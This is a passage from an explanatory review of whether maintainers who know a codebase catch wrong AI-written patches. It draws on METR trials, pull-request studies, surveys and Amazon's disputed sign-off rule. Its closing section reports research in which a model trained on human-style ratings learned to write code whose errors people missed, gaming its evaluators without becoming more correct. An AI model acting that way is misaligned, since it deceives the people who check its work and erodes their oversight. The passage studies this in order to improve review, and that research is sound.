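| Unwritten requirements | Old accounts with capitals must keep working | Bo can't log in |
| Callers (other code that uses the function) | The sign-up page calls `find_user` to check that an address is free | Someone can open a second account as `Bo@Example.com` |
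| Past failures | A similar change once locked out hundreds of customers | The same complaints will come back |
| Conventions | One shared function does all the tidying of addresses | The patch puts a second copy of that logic somewhere else |

Neither the function nor its test shows any sign of the old accounts. An experienced outsider might still wonder whether every saved address is in lower case, and could ask somebody or search the database, but a maintainer already knows. Familiarity should therefore matter most when reviewers are too rushed to look things up, and least in projects that have written their rules down.

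Developers in a trial by the research organisation METR described the same problem. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that one developer complained that the model didn't know about a "weird case of backwards compatibility" that required keeping a particular line. Another compared the AI to a new contributor who edits the wrong place.

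### How maintainers judged patches that passed the tests

The best evidence on maintainers' verdicts comes from a later study by METR (2026). Four active maintainers took part, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for real issues in those projects. Of these, 265 had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people have checked for unfair tests.

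The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in a private copy of each project as it stood when the issue was open. They either accepted a patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason for each request. The automatic checks that normally run on each change weren't available, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader. It also asked them to overlook missing tests.

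METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, without revealing which patches came from models. METR acknowledges that the maintainers may sometimes have guessed a patch's source. They could have recognised a patch from their own project's history, and models' code often has a distinctive style.

The maintainers approved only 32 of the 47 human patches (68%). METR's averages imply that they approved about 40% of the 265 agent patches that had passed the tests and sent back roughly 160. To allow for the maintainers' strictness, METR divides the agents' approval rate by the human one. The result is about 59%, so about two in five of the agents' patches would still fail, which METR rounds to "roughly half". This adjustment is uncertain because, with only 47 human patches, the true human approval rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. The adjusted failure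 rate could therefore be anywhere from a quarter to a half.

METR charts the maintainers' reasons for each model but gives no totals, so the exact numbers of rejections for correctness and for quality are unclear, though both kinds were common. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that "a meaningful chunk" of the rejected patches had basic functional errors and didn't solve the problem, despite passing the tests. Such errors became more frequent between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as more patches passed the tests. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would once have failed the tests passed them, and their only fault was poor code quality, such as bad style or disregard for the project's standards. GPT-5 did worse on quality than the Anthropic models. All five models are now out of date.

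The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being acceptable. Assuming every approved patch scored at least 80%, about a third of the agents' rejected patches did too, compared with about half of the rejected human patches. Most of the agents' rejected patches therefore needed more than minor changes, although a low score can reflect messy code as well as wrong code.

The third reason a maintainer could give was that the patch broke other code, a fault that knowledge of the project ought to help most in spotting. Simon Ritter, an executive at the Java company Azul, said in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) that the maintainers rarely gave this reason. He takes this as a sign that patches that pass the tests generally work for the project. But in Wang, Pradel and Liu's audit of patches for the same benchmark, half of the 22 wrong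 patches fixed the issue but broke something else. The agents were different, and METR's maintainers may have recorded some faults of this kind under another reason. They may also have missed some, since they had no automatic checks.

METR's study can't settle whether maintainers accept wrong patches, because it used their own verdicts as the standard. The closest it comes to a test is a set of 31 patches that had failed the benchmark's tests. These covered 27 issues, and the maintainers considered a patch valid for only one. METR counts that case as an error in the tests, not a mistake by the maintainers. It didn't choose the 31 patches at random, and they were probably easier to fault than patches that pass the tests.

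No one from outside the projects judged the same patches, so METR's study doesn't show that familiarity made the maintainers stricter or more accurate. Their strictness also varied. After METR's adjustment, approval was 18 percentage points below the test pass rate for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one maintainer in the study, so the difference could come from the projects or from the people.

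### Developers at work in their own projects

Becker and colleagues' trial shows how people who know a codebase well treat a model's code while they work. It involved 16 developers and 246 tasks in large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

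The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's code suggestions. All of them said they had to modify AI-generated code, 56% said they often had to make major changes, and three quarters said they read every line. In the screen recordings the researchers analysed, developers who were allowed to use AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, or around ten minutes of a two-hour task.

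The developers did not accept suggestions carelessly, but this doesn't show that they could tell good suggestions from bad, because nobody checked which of the rejected suggestions would have worked or which of the accepted ones contained faults. Rejecting a suggestion also does little harm when a developer can immediately ask for another, whereas rejecting a finished patch may leave a bug in the program for weeks.

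The tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers believed afterwards that it had cut the time by 20%. Knowing their projects didn't help them judge how useful the AI was. But they could have overrated its usefulness and still spotted its errors, and correcting those errors may be part of the reason they were slower.

Before each task in the second half of the trial, the developers rated their experience of that type of task from 1 to 5. AI slowed them down more on tasks they rated 4 or 5, and on tasks for which they expected to need little documentation. They may have noticed more faults in familiar areas, but a simpler explanation is that they were already fast there and had less to gain. Becker and colleagues call the evidence moderate and warn that the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably. Even five years in a project can leave gaps in a developer's knowledge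 of the code. One developer learned from Cursor that their codebase contained a helper function they had never heard of.

The slowdown may have disappeared. In an update, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI among ten of the original developers, and 4% less among 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. The update has no new figures on how carefully developers checked the code, or on whether familiarity with the codebase made a difference.

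### Ownership and review before coding agents

Long before agents wrote code, researchers studied who knows a codebase. They measured ownership by each person's commits, lines of code, or years since first contribution, and found that a few core developers typically make about 80% of a project's contributions.

Studies of human-written code also linked familiarity to how review goes. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that the outcome of a proposed change and the time it takes depend partly on the contributor's track record, the size of the change and the reviewers' workload. However, a track record reflects how well people on the project know the contributor, not how well the reviewer knows the code.

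Paul and colleagues compared caught and missed security defects in Chromium OS and found that reviews were more likely to catch a defect when the author and the reviewer had often reviewed each other's work. Such pairs probably work on the same parts of the system, so shared knowledge of the code may explain the result. But they also know each other's habits, and the study's measure can't separate that from knowledge of the code.

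Defects escaped more often in files with many earlier commits. The measure counts changes by anyone, so this doesn't show that reviewers are less careful in code they know well. Frequently changed files may simply be more complicated.

### What happens to agents' changes in real projects

On GitHub, a contributor proposes a change as a pull request, and someone with permission merges it into the project or closes it. Since 2025, researchers have studied thousands of pull requests made with agents. Most of these studies don't record how well the reviewers knew the project.

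In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) scored 1,701 developers by the share of their project's pull requests that each had written or reviewed. They classed the 390 highest-scoring developers as "core" and the rest as "peripheral".

| | Core | Peripheral |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pull requests accepted | 72.8% | 72.3% |
| Review comments (median) | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Accepted pull requests that developers had modified | 28.3% | 23.5% |
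| Merged without any automatic checks | 11.2% | 19.1% |

Core and peripheral developers accepted the same share of agents' changes, but core developers seem to have examined them more. In one case, a core developer tidied the formatting of an agent's fix and cleaned up its tests until every check passed. In another, a peripheral developer and the agent made several failed attempts, and the developer then merged the result with two checks still failing.

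The difference may be smaller than it looks. The figures on automatic checks cover people who both gave the agent its task and merged the result, so these developers were judging changes they had asked for. Core developers also used agents more for tests and documentation, and less for bug fixes. In addition, Cynthia and colleagues appear to have used a single cut-off for all 1,391 projects, so someone who handled half of the pull requests in a tiny project would score higher than a maintainer who handled 3% of a huge one. Some of the "peripheral" developers may therefore know their code very well.

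Even with matching acceptance rates, reviewers may differ greatly in their ability to detect wrong patches. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patches are wrong. Reviewers who accept 84% of the correct patches and 24% of the wrong ones will accept 720 patches, 48 of them wrong. Reviewers who can't tell correct patches from wrong ones and accept 72% of each will also accept 720, but 144 of those will be wrong.

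Acceptance rates also depend heavily on which projects and agents researchers choose. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), projects accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of people's. Five projects that *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined accepted 41% of agents' and 80% of people's, and the same maintainers reviewed both kinds. Nearly all the agent changes in those five projects came from Devin.

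In the five projects, the gap between the agents' and people's acceptance rates arose before approval. Once someone other than the author had approved a pull request, maintainers merged 95% of the agents' and 96% of the people's. Without such approval, 61% of the people's pull requests were still merged, mostly by their authors, compared with 12% of the agents'. A low acceptance rate for agents may therefore reflect who has the right to merge as much as the quality of the code.

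In the project crewAI, an agent proposed deleting two lines, and nobody approved the change. Four weeks later, a developer proposed the same deletion. Another contributor approved it within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that. Perhaps the developer had explained the problem better or knew whom to ask. The first patch counts as a rejection and the second as an acceptance, although they were identical.

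Reasons for rejecting agent pull requests are often missing or have little to do with the code. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 600 rejected agent pull requests and found that only 133 (22%) had failed because of problems in the code. In the largest group, reviewers had abandoned the pull request. Others were duplicates or features that the project didn't want. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found that reviewers left no clear reason for 67.9% of the rejections in its sample.

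It is just as hard to tell how closely anyone looked at the accepted changes. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) gives these averages across projects for merged pull requests, counting the person who ran the agent as the author:

| Human review | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only by the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| By one other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
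| By several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Nobody but the submitter reviewed about three quarters of the merged agent changes, compared with about half of the human ones. Whether the submitter of an agent change counts as an independent reviewer depends on the definition, since the agent wrote the code. These submitters may know the project well, but they also want their change merged. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found a similar pattern, with submitters themselves merging 77.5% of the accepted agent pull requests and 57.6% of the human ones.

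*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) points out that maintainers can read a change without leaving a trace, so some of the missing reviews did take place. A pull request can also look well reviewed when only software has commented on it. Among the reviewed agent pull requests in that study, 57.6% had comments only from AI agents and 8.1% only from people. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), 288 of 364 merged agent pull requests showed no sign that a person had asked for changes or made any.

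When maintainers do comment, they often supply knowledge an outsider lacks. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Khelifi and colleagues in which most interventions on agents' pull requests were guidance, such as enforcing the project's conventions or explaining its context. It also cites a study by Haider and Zimmermann, which found that functional correctness was the most frequent theme of review comments. Asdaque and colleagues describe a pull request to the error-tracking project Sentry that went through a long review because the code didn't fit the project's existing privacy rules and integration standards. These comments show that maintainers notice such problems, but they don't record the problems maintainers missed.

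### Does familiarity lead to quick approval?

Familiarity could also make reviewers careless. Someone who has approved a hundred sound changes to a file may barely read the next one, and a maintainer who is sure how a module works may not notice that a patch has changed how it works. In the eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), some participants said they review changes less thoroughly when they come from senior colleagues or people they know. Paul and colleagues, however, found that pairs who often reviewed each other caught more security defects. Both findings can be true if such pairs read less but know better where to look.

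Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tested whether reviewers relax as they get used to agents. They analyzed 11,429 reviews from about seven months of 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews in which people requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. About half of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

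Yu and colleagues also report a larger rise, from 27.9% to 42.4%, between the earliest and latest tenths of all the reviews. The smaller figure is more reliable because it comes from comparing the same people over time. The latest tenth may come mainly from the few people who reviewed most, and they may have been more approving from the start.

Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments by the end, and those whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues think this points to habituation, in which people inspect code less after repeated good experiences. But approving a patch normally takes fewer comments than asking for changes, so an improvement in the agents' code would also have raised approvals and reduced comments, even if everyone had read as closely as before.

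In the same projects, the approval rate for human-written changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June while the rate for agents' changes rose, so the reviewers didn't simply become more lenient. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the agents' quality and can't rule out that the agents got better. All four of the main agents in the study received updates during 2025. The median delay before a review also grew, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but that includes the time a pull request spent waiting and doesn't show how long anyone spent reading it.

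Even if habituation is the right explanation, it is habituation to agents, which is different from familiarity with the code. Yu and colleagues didn't record how well the reviewers knew the code, or compare files the reviewers worked on every week with ones they had never touched. The idea that maintainers approve changes with little scrutiny in the areas they trust most therefore remains untested, as does the idea that they review best there.

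No study seems to have randomised codebase familiarity. METR randomised the use of AI, and the repository studies didn't randomise anything. Researchers can't easily assign someone to spend five years on a project, but they could have maintainers of two projects, such as pytest and scikit-learn, review the same mix of correct and wrong patches from both. If each group did better on its own project, general experience couldn't explain the result, because each group would have the same general experience when reviewing both sets of patches.

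## Surveys, interviews and workplace rules on who should review

Teams have to decide who reviews machine-generated changes without waiting for such an experiment. Surveys and interviews can show what evidence reviewers ask for and when they skip checks, but not whether they can tell a wrong patch from a correct one.

### What developers wanted from repair tools

In June 2021, before agents were common, Noller, Gao and colleagues surveyed 103 software practitioners, most of them developers, for *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair* (2022). Of these, 72% were willing to review patches from repair tools, and the same share would look at no more than five before losing interest. Extra test cases were the most popular form of reassurance, with 93% saying these would increase their trust.

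The researchers then ran five repair tools on 60 faults in C programs. They used the survey to set the limits, allowing one hour per fault and counting only the first ten patches. When the tools had to locate the faults themselves, the most productive one, Fix2Fit, found plausible patches for 14 faults, but a developer reviewing the first ten patches for each would have seen a correct one for only two faults.

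### What reviewers say they check now

Reviewers say they rely less on tests when a machine wrote the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost* and *Plausible Is Not Enough* report this from an October 2026 survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Researchers at the University of Saskatchewan recruited them by emailing people who work on open-source projects and advertising on LinkedIn. About half of the respondents had reviewed code for more than seven years, and a third for three years or less. They answered matching questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. The questions covered all kinds of changes, not just fixes.

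| | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason to approve: tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Main reason to approve: reviewer can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block a change if they couldn't verify part of it in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would approve it and note the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Would accept without further explanation if automatic checks pass: | | |
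| – documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| – restructuring meant to leave behaviour unchanged | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| – security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The real differences may be smaller than reported. The question about human authors always came first, which invited respondents to contrast the two, and the last set of questions emphasized explanation more when the author was an AI.

Senior reviewers did not report being more cautious about AI than junior ones. The correlation between years of reviewing and how much extra explanation people wanted for AI changes was 0.05 (interval −0.08 to 0.17), so any link is weak. Experience also didn't predict who initially trusted AI changes less.

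In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study, some newcomers said they were more cautious because mistakes had worse consequences for them. One had made an error in a business rule that the team had to undo. The study presents this caution as evidence against the view that beginners accept wrong answers because they know less, but a careful beginner can still not know what to check.

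### When they skip checks

Skipping a review can keep a wrong patch out of the project, at least for a while. In the Saskatchewan survey, 65% of respondents said they were more likely to postpone or skip an AI pull request with a vague, generic description, and 51% said the same of very large changes that the author hadn't divided up.

Several developers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) said they reviewed production code more strictly than internal or experimental code. This is a sensible way to save time unless the experimental code later goes into production.

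Developers who review code carefully don't always supervise the agent carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command or reading a file, without looking closely. A command can delete data without leaving a trace in the patch. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than others, perhaps because the heaviest users both hear of more incidents and approve more actions.

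*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, from July 2026, collects practitioners' explanations for lapses in checking. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gathered 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads, narrowed them to about 9,100 relevant ones from 2025 and 2026, and drew a random sample of 3,100. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the claims and attached a quotation to each. The researchers then built, largely by hand, a theory of 26 factors and 67 links between them.

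Two of the links bear directly on expertise. Reviewers skim as the volume of code grows, and polished code makes them less suspicious. One practitioner complained that "seniors are rubber-stamping code that looks idiomatic but hides subtle bugs". Others said they had become more suspicious, and one read every line as if an overconfident junior had written it. These are arguments rather than measurements. The researchers also warn that vocal early adopters and companies with something to sell are overrepresented, and that AI may have written some of the texts.

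### Reported caution and observed behaviour

People often misreport how they review code. Butler and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which every programmer looked at the author's profile picture, though only 2% said they had. In paid surveys, some answers may not come from developers at all. Wu, Wermke and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions after checking for duplicates, bots and rushed answers. One rejected answer began "A strong survey response would be:". The Saskatchewan survey had no such checks, but it didn't pay its respondents, so they had less reason to cheat.

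Experiments give mixed support to what reviewers say about AI authorship. In the Saskatchewan survey, 65% of respondents reported lower initial trust in AI pull requests. But *Plausible Is Not Enough* describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no clear effect, though developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complicated. In a smaller study by Tang and colleagues, 28 students repaired generated code, and they checked it more in some ways and did better when they knew that a language model had written it.

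Records of real projects are also mixed. *3100 Opinions* includes a GitHub analysis in which over half of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, but by early 2026 that share had fallen to near the rate for human changes. The drop fits the caution people report. However, Yu and colleagues found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less as they got used to agents. Wu, Wermke and colleagues cite usage records in which experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than new users but also interrupt the agent more often. Experience with the tool may therefore affect when people check more than it affects how much they check.

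Even when reviewers accurately report being cautious, their caution is weak evidence that they can detect wrong fixes. Reviewers who decide to be stricter with AI code may accept fewer wrong patches only because they reject more patches of every kind. Most respondents said they rely on reasoning through the critical cases, which works only if they think of the right cases. The programmers who judged model-written assertions missed half of the wrong ones, and those who missed them felt as sure as those who caught them.

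### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Some workplace rules assume that senior engineers will catch what others miss. Amazon reportedly introduced one in March 2026, but the company denies it.

The Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for Amazon's retail technology, called staff to a meeting on 10 March about a series of outages. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) summarised the report for Fortune. According to the newspaper's account of the briefing note, quoted in the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off "any AI-assisted changes".

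Amazon told Fortune that it does not require this sign-off. In a statement, it called reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools "false". It said that only one of the outages it reviewed had involved AI tools, and none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool took from an outdated internal wiki. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an earlier version of a document for the meeting had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. It is therefore unclear whether the sign-off rule ever took effect.

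NDTV, citing Business Insider, also reported that Treadwell announced temporary practices that would add "controlled friction" to changes in about 335 systems that directly affect customers, as part of a 90-day safety reset. Unlike the disputed rule, which depends on the rank of the person making the change, this one depends on which system is being changed.

If Amazon's account is right, the outage only weakly supports senior sign-off. None of these reports gives the engineer's rank. A second engineer who knew that the wiki page was out of date could have prevented the mistake, and that knowledge depends more on familiarity with the system than on seniority.

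### The case for senior sign-off and the objections

The best evidence for requiring a senior engineer's sign-off is indirect. In controlled experiments, experienced programmers fixed more bugs than less experienced ones, even when both had seen a bad patch. The Pragmatic Engineer suggests that less experienced engineers at Amazon may have over-trusted AI output, but that is a guess about what caused the outages. A sign-off also adds a second reader, which could help whatever that reader's rank. None of these sources compares how many wrong patches a company accepted before and after introducing such a rule.

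The objection about senior engineers' time has more evidence than the other common objections. In the Saskatchewan survey, 78% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI ones became common, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. Suppose a team has two seniors and eight juniors, and each junior submits three AI-assisted changes a day. If a careful review takes 20 minutes, the rule will take four hours of each senior's day. If agents double the juniors' output, it will take eight hours. The seniors would then have to delay changes or read them less closely. Practitioners quoted in *3100 Opinions* say reviewers mostly read less closely, though the study didn't measure this.

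Another worry is that each approver will rely on the other. As an invented example, suppose a junior engineer misses 40% of the wrong patches an agent produces and a senior misses 20%. If they check independently, only 8% get past both. If the junior becomes less careful and misses 70%, 14% get through, still far less than the 40% that got past the junior alone before the rule. But if the senior also becomes less careful and misses 60%, 42% get through, slightly more than before. So the rule would do harm only if both became much less careful.

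It is unknown whether they would. *Plausible Is Not Enough* cites interviews and focus groups by Alami and colleagues, in which peer review turned individual responsibility into collective accountability. Sharing accountability could make both people feel responsible, or it could let each leave the checking to the other. Some practitioners in *3100 Opinions* argue that people review more carefully when the team holds them responsible for the result, so a rule might work better if it specified what each approver must check.

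The argument about lost practice is plausible but untested. *3100 Opinions* proposes that people learn to review by writing code, reviewing closely and getting thorough feedback, so shallow reviews today would produce weaker reviewers later. The students who handed design decisions to AI during a semester-long project described a similar loss of judgement. But a sign-off rule doesn't stop juniors from checking their own changes, and it could bring them more feedback if seniors explain their decisions. In the Saskatchewan survey, 54 of the 195 people who gave usable answers about communication said their reviews of AI changes had become more transactional or less like mentoring. One had "stopped writing long educational comments" on changes that looked like unedited AI output.

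The reported rule also does not cover AI-assisted changes by senior engineers, whose work already gets an easier reception. In Butler and colleagues' study, engineers rated identical code higher when it was attributed to a principal engineer. They also cite an analysis of more than two million reviews at Google in which senior engineers had about 62% lower odds of strong pushback than junior ones. Senior engineers may well write better code, but Butler and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that bias could explain a third of the difference. A rule based on the author's rank therefore adds scrutiny for junior engineers, whose work reviewers already treat more strictly.

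Reviewers more often suggest rules about the change than about who should review it. When the Saskatchewan researchers asked what guideline people would introduce for AI pull requests, 57 of 171 usable answers called for evidence suited to the type of change, such as a plan for undoing a database update. Another 26 wanted risky changes to go to the people responsible for that area. Open-source policies usually ask for human involvement without specifying seniority. *Who Pays the Review Cost* cites a study by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects they examined. Of those 118, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure.

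Practitioners in *3100 Opinions* expect risk-based rules to cause less delay than rules that cover every change, because routine changes can go through with only automatic checks. Nobody has shown that risk-based rules catch more wrong patches, but they would give a reviewer's knowledge of the code more weight than job title. A junior engineer who maintains the login system could approve an agent's fix to it, but a principal engineer from another team could not.

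## Whether human review can keep pace with more capable models

Even well-chosen reviewers can receive more fixes than they have time to read. The number of wrong fixes that get into a program depends on three quantities:

wrong fixes accepted = fixes submitted × share that are wrong × share of the wrong ones that reviewers miss

A better model should get fewer fixes wrong, but teams may use it to produce many more of them, and the errors it still makes may be harder to spot. Here is an invented example:

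| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes submitted | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share that are wrong | 40% | 10% |
| Share of wrong fixes missed | 30% | 60% |
| Wrong fixes accepted | 12 | 60 |

An individual fix from the newer model is safer to accept. If reviewers accept every correct fix, 12 of the 72 accepted fixes are wrong with the older model (17%), compared with 60 of 960 with the newer one (6%). The program still ends up with five times as many bad fixes. To keep the number at 12, reviewers would have to miss only 12% of the newer model's wrong fixes while reviewing ten times as many fixes in total. But the newer model repairs 900 faults and the older one 60, so the project may well be better off overall, unless one of the newer model's 60 bad fixes leaves a serious security hole.

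The share of wrong fixes that reviewers miss can double even if the reviewers are as good as before. Suppose an older model produces 40 wrong fixes, 24 with obvious errors and 16 with subtle ones, and reviewers miss 10% of the obvious errors and 60% of the subtle ones. They then miss 2.4 + 9.6 = 12 of the 40 wrong fixes, or 30%. If a newer model makes only subtle errors, the same reviewers miss 60% of its wrong fixes.

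### How many fixes arrive

The rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, shows how much code a few people can now produce. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating 535,496 lines from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, ran about 64 copies of its model Claude at a time, and at their fastest they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The finished change added just over a million lines. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer would need more than a year of full-time work to read it.

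Sumner relied on other checks. At least two more copies of Claude reviewed each piece of new code. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and Sumner had instructed them to assume the change was wrong. Sumner watched the output for problems and corrected the process that generated the code instead of the code itself. Before the merge, the program had to pass its entire test suite, which makes over a million checks on each operating system.

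About eight weeks after the merge, the team knew of 19 regressions (things that used to work and no longer did) and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, the program always runs whatever is inside an `assert`. Rust removes `debug_assert!` and everything inside it from the version that users receive. One `debug_assert!` contained a call that the program needed, so the program worked for developers but not for users. A reviewer who didn't know this detail of Rust would have seen nothing odd when comparing the Zig and Rust code line by line.

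Nineteen known mistakes is a small number for a million lines of code, though there may be others that nobody has noticed. A port is also easier to check than a repair, because reviewers can use the old program to see what the new one should do.

Bun's numbers are much smaller for fixes. The team runs a fuzzer around the clock, a program that feeds unusual inputs to other software to make it fail. When it finds a bug, Claude writes a fix and a person reviews it. By July the fuzzer had run Bun's parsers 100 billion times, which had led to only about 15 pull requests. A team can't submit more fixes than it has found faults, so in well-tested code the number may stay manageable even if writing a fix takes almost no effort.

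That limit rises as models get better at finding faults, and people then have to confirm what the tools report. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* summarises a study in which researchers ran scanners over 2,315 pieces of code that developers had obtained from ChatGPT. Running the scanners was fairly easy, but working out which of the many warnings were real took so long that it became the main limit on how many files the researchers could analyse. They confirmed 56 vulnerabilities.

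Most reviewers in the Saskatchewan survey reported having more to review. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* cites research in which AI-generated contributions needed more rounds of review than human-written ones, so review work may grow faster than the number of changes. Zietsman (2026), who argues for precise specifications as the remedy, cites a survey of Google engineers in which heavier AI use was associated with higher output and more instability, and engineers spent the time they saved writing code on checking it. This evidence covers all kinds of changes and gives no growth rate for fixes, so the tenfold increase in the example is only an illustration.

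### What share of them are wrong

Newer models do repair more when researchers keep the faults the same. In October 2024, the researchers behind *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* gave GPT-4o the vulnerabilities they had found, and about half of its attempts at detection and repair succeeded. In September 2025 they tried three newer models on the 56 vulnerabilities:

| | Detected | Repaired |
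|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46 | 42 (75%) |
| GPT-5 | 44 | 44 (79%) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 45 | 43 (77%) |

If the failure rate for repairs fell from half to just under a quarter, a team could submit about twice as many fixes with the same number of failures. All these models are well out of date. The vulnerabilities were also ones that scanners can find, and the code samples were short and often couldn't be compiled, so the researchers judged most repairs by reading and rescanning them. On 1Password's harder vulnerabilities, models from 2026 produced a clean fix only about a quarter of the time.

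FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's change. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers marked some requirements as "blockers", meaning they would refuse any change that failed one. A change that fails a blocker scores zero, and any other change scores between 0 and 100% according to the weighted criteria it meets.

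Scores have risen from one model to the next on the same version of the benchmark. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives 47.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 53.3% for its successor GPT-6 Astra on version 1.1, and 42.0% and 50.0% for two successive models of Cognition's own. Then, in October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks with more blockers, and every model in the comparison did worse:

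| | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

These scores can't be turned directly into a share of wrong fixes. Since no change scores more than 100%, at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's attempts must have passed all the blockers, and up to 54.5% may have failed at least one. But many of the tasks aren't repairs, and a change can fail a blocker without being wrong. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. For multi-line warnings, it sent only the first line through the function and wrote the rest straight to the error output. The user would see the same text, but the maintainer's criteria ruled this out because a later change to the function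 would affect only the first line.

Other blockers do concern correctness. Cognition added more criteria for thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs even when the request mentions only one place, which the GPAC patch failed to do.

Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 are only about 10 points apart on the easier tasks, but about 28 points apart on the harder ones. Cognition says that people increasingly want stronger models to work on their own from informal requests. If teams give each new model harder work, the share of wrong fixes that reviewers see may fall much more slowly between versions than it does on a fixed set of faults.

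### What share reviewers miss

To find out whether people miss more errors as models improve, researchers would have to give similar reviewers fixes that a series of models wrote for the same faults. Most experiments with human reviewers use code from one period, and their tasks and participants differ too much for their results to be combined to show a trend.

An older experiment did compare two versions of one model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The worry is that a model can raise its ratings by making mistakes that people don't notice instead of by being right more often.

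The researchers watched people check programs and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and didn't try complicated inputs. The researchers had too few human ratings to train on, so they imitated this habit by rewarding a small model, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem. This substitute for human ratings matched individual people's verdicts almost as well as those people matched one another, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63.

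Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after this training. They had ten minutes per program, could run the code, and didn't know which version of the model had written it. The training hardly changed how often the programs were correct, but the students' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points. Their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that both versions got wrong, the share of programs they wrongly approved rose by 18.3 points.

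Wen and colleagues found that the trained model wrote less readable programs, which passed the students' own tests and contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for. As in the invented example, the errors went from obvious to subtle, but here the model didn't get better at the task. Something similar could happen if developers train an agent to pass tests and reviewers then rely on tests of the same kind. Experienced reviewers might do better if they try more demanding inputs, but the experiment didn't include an experienced group for comparison.

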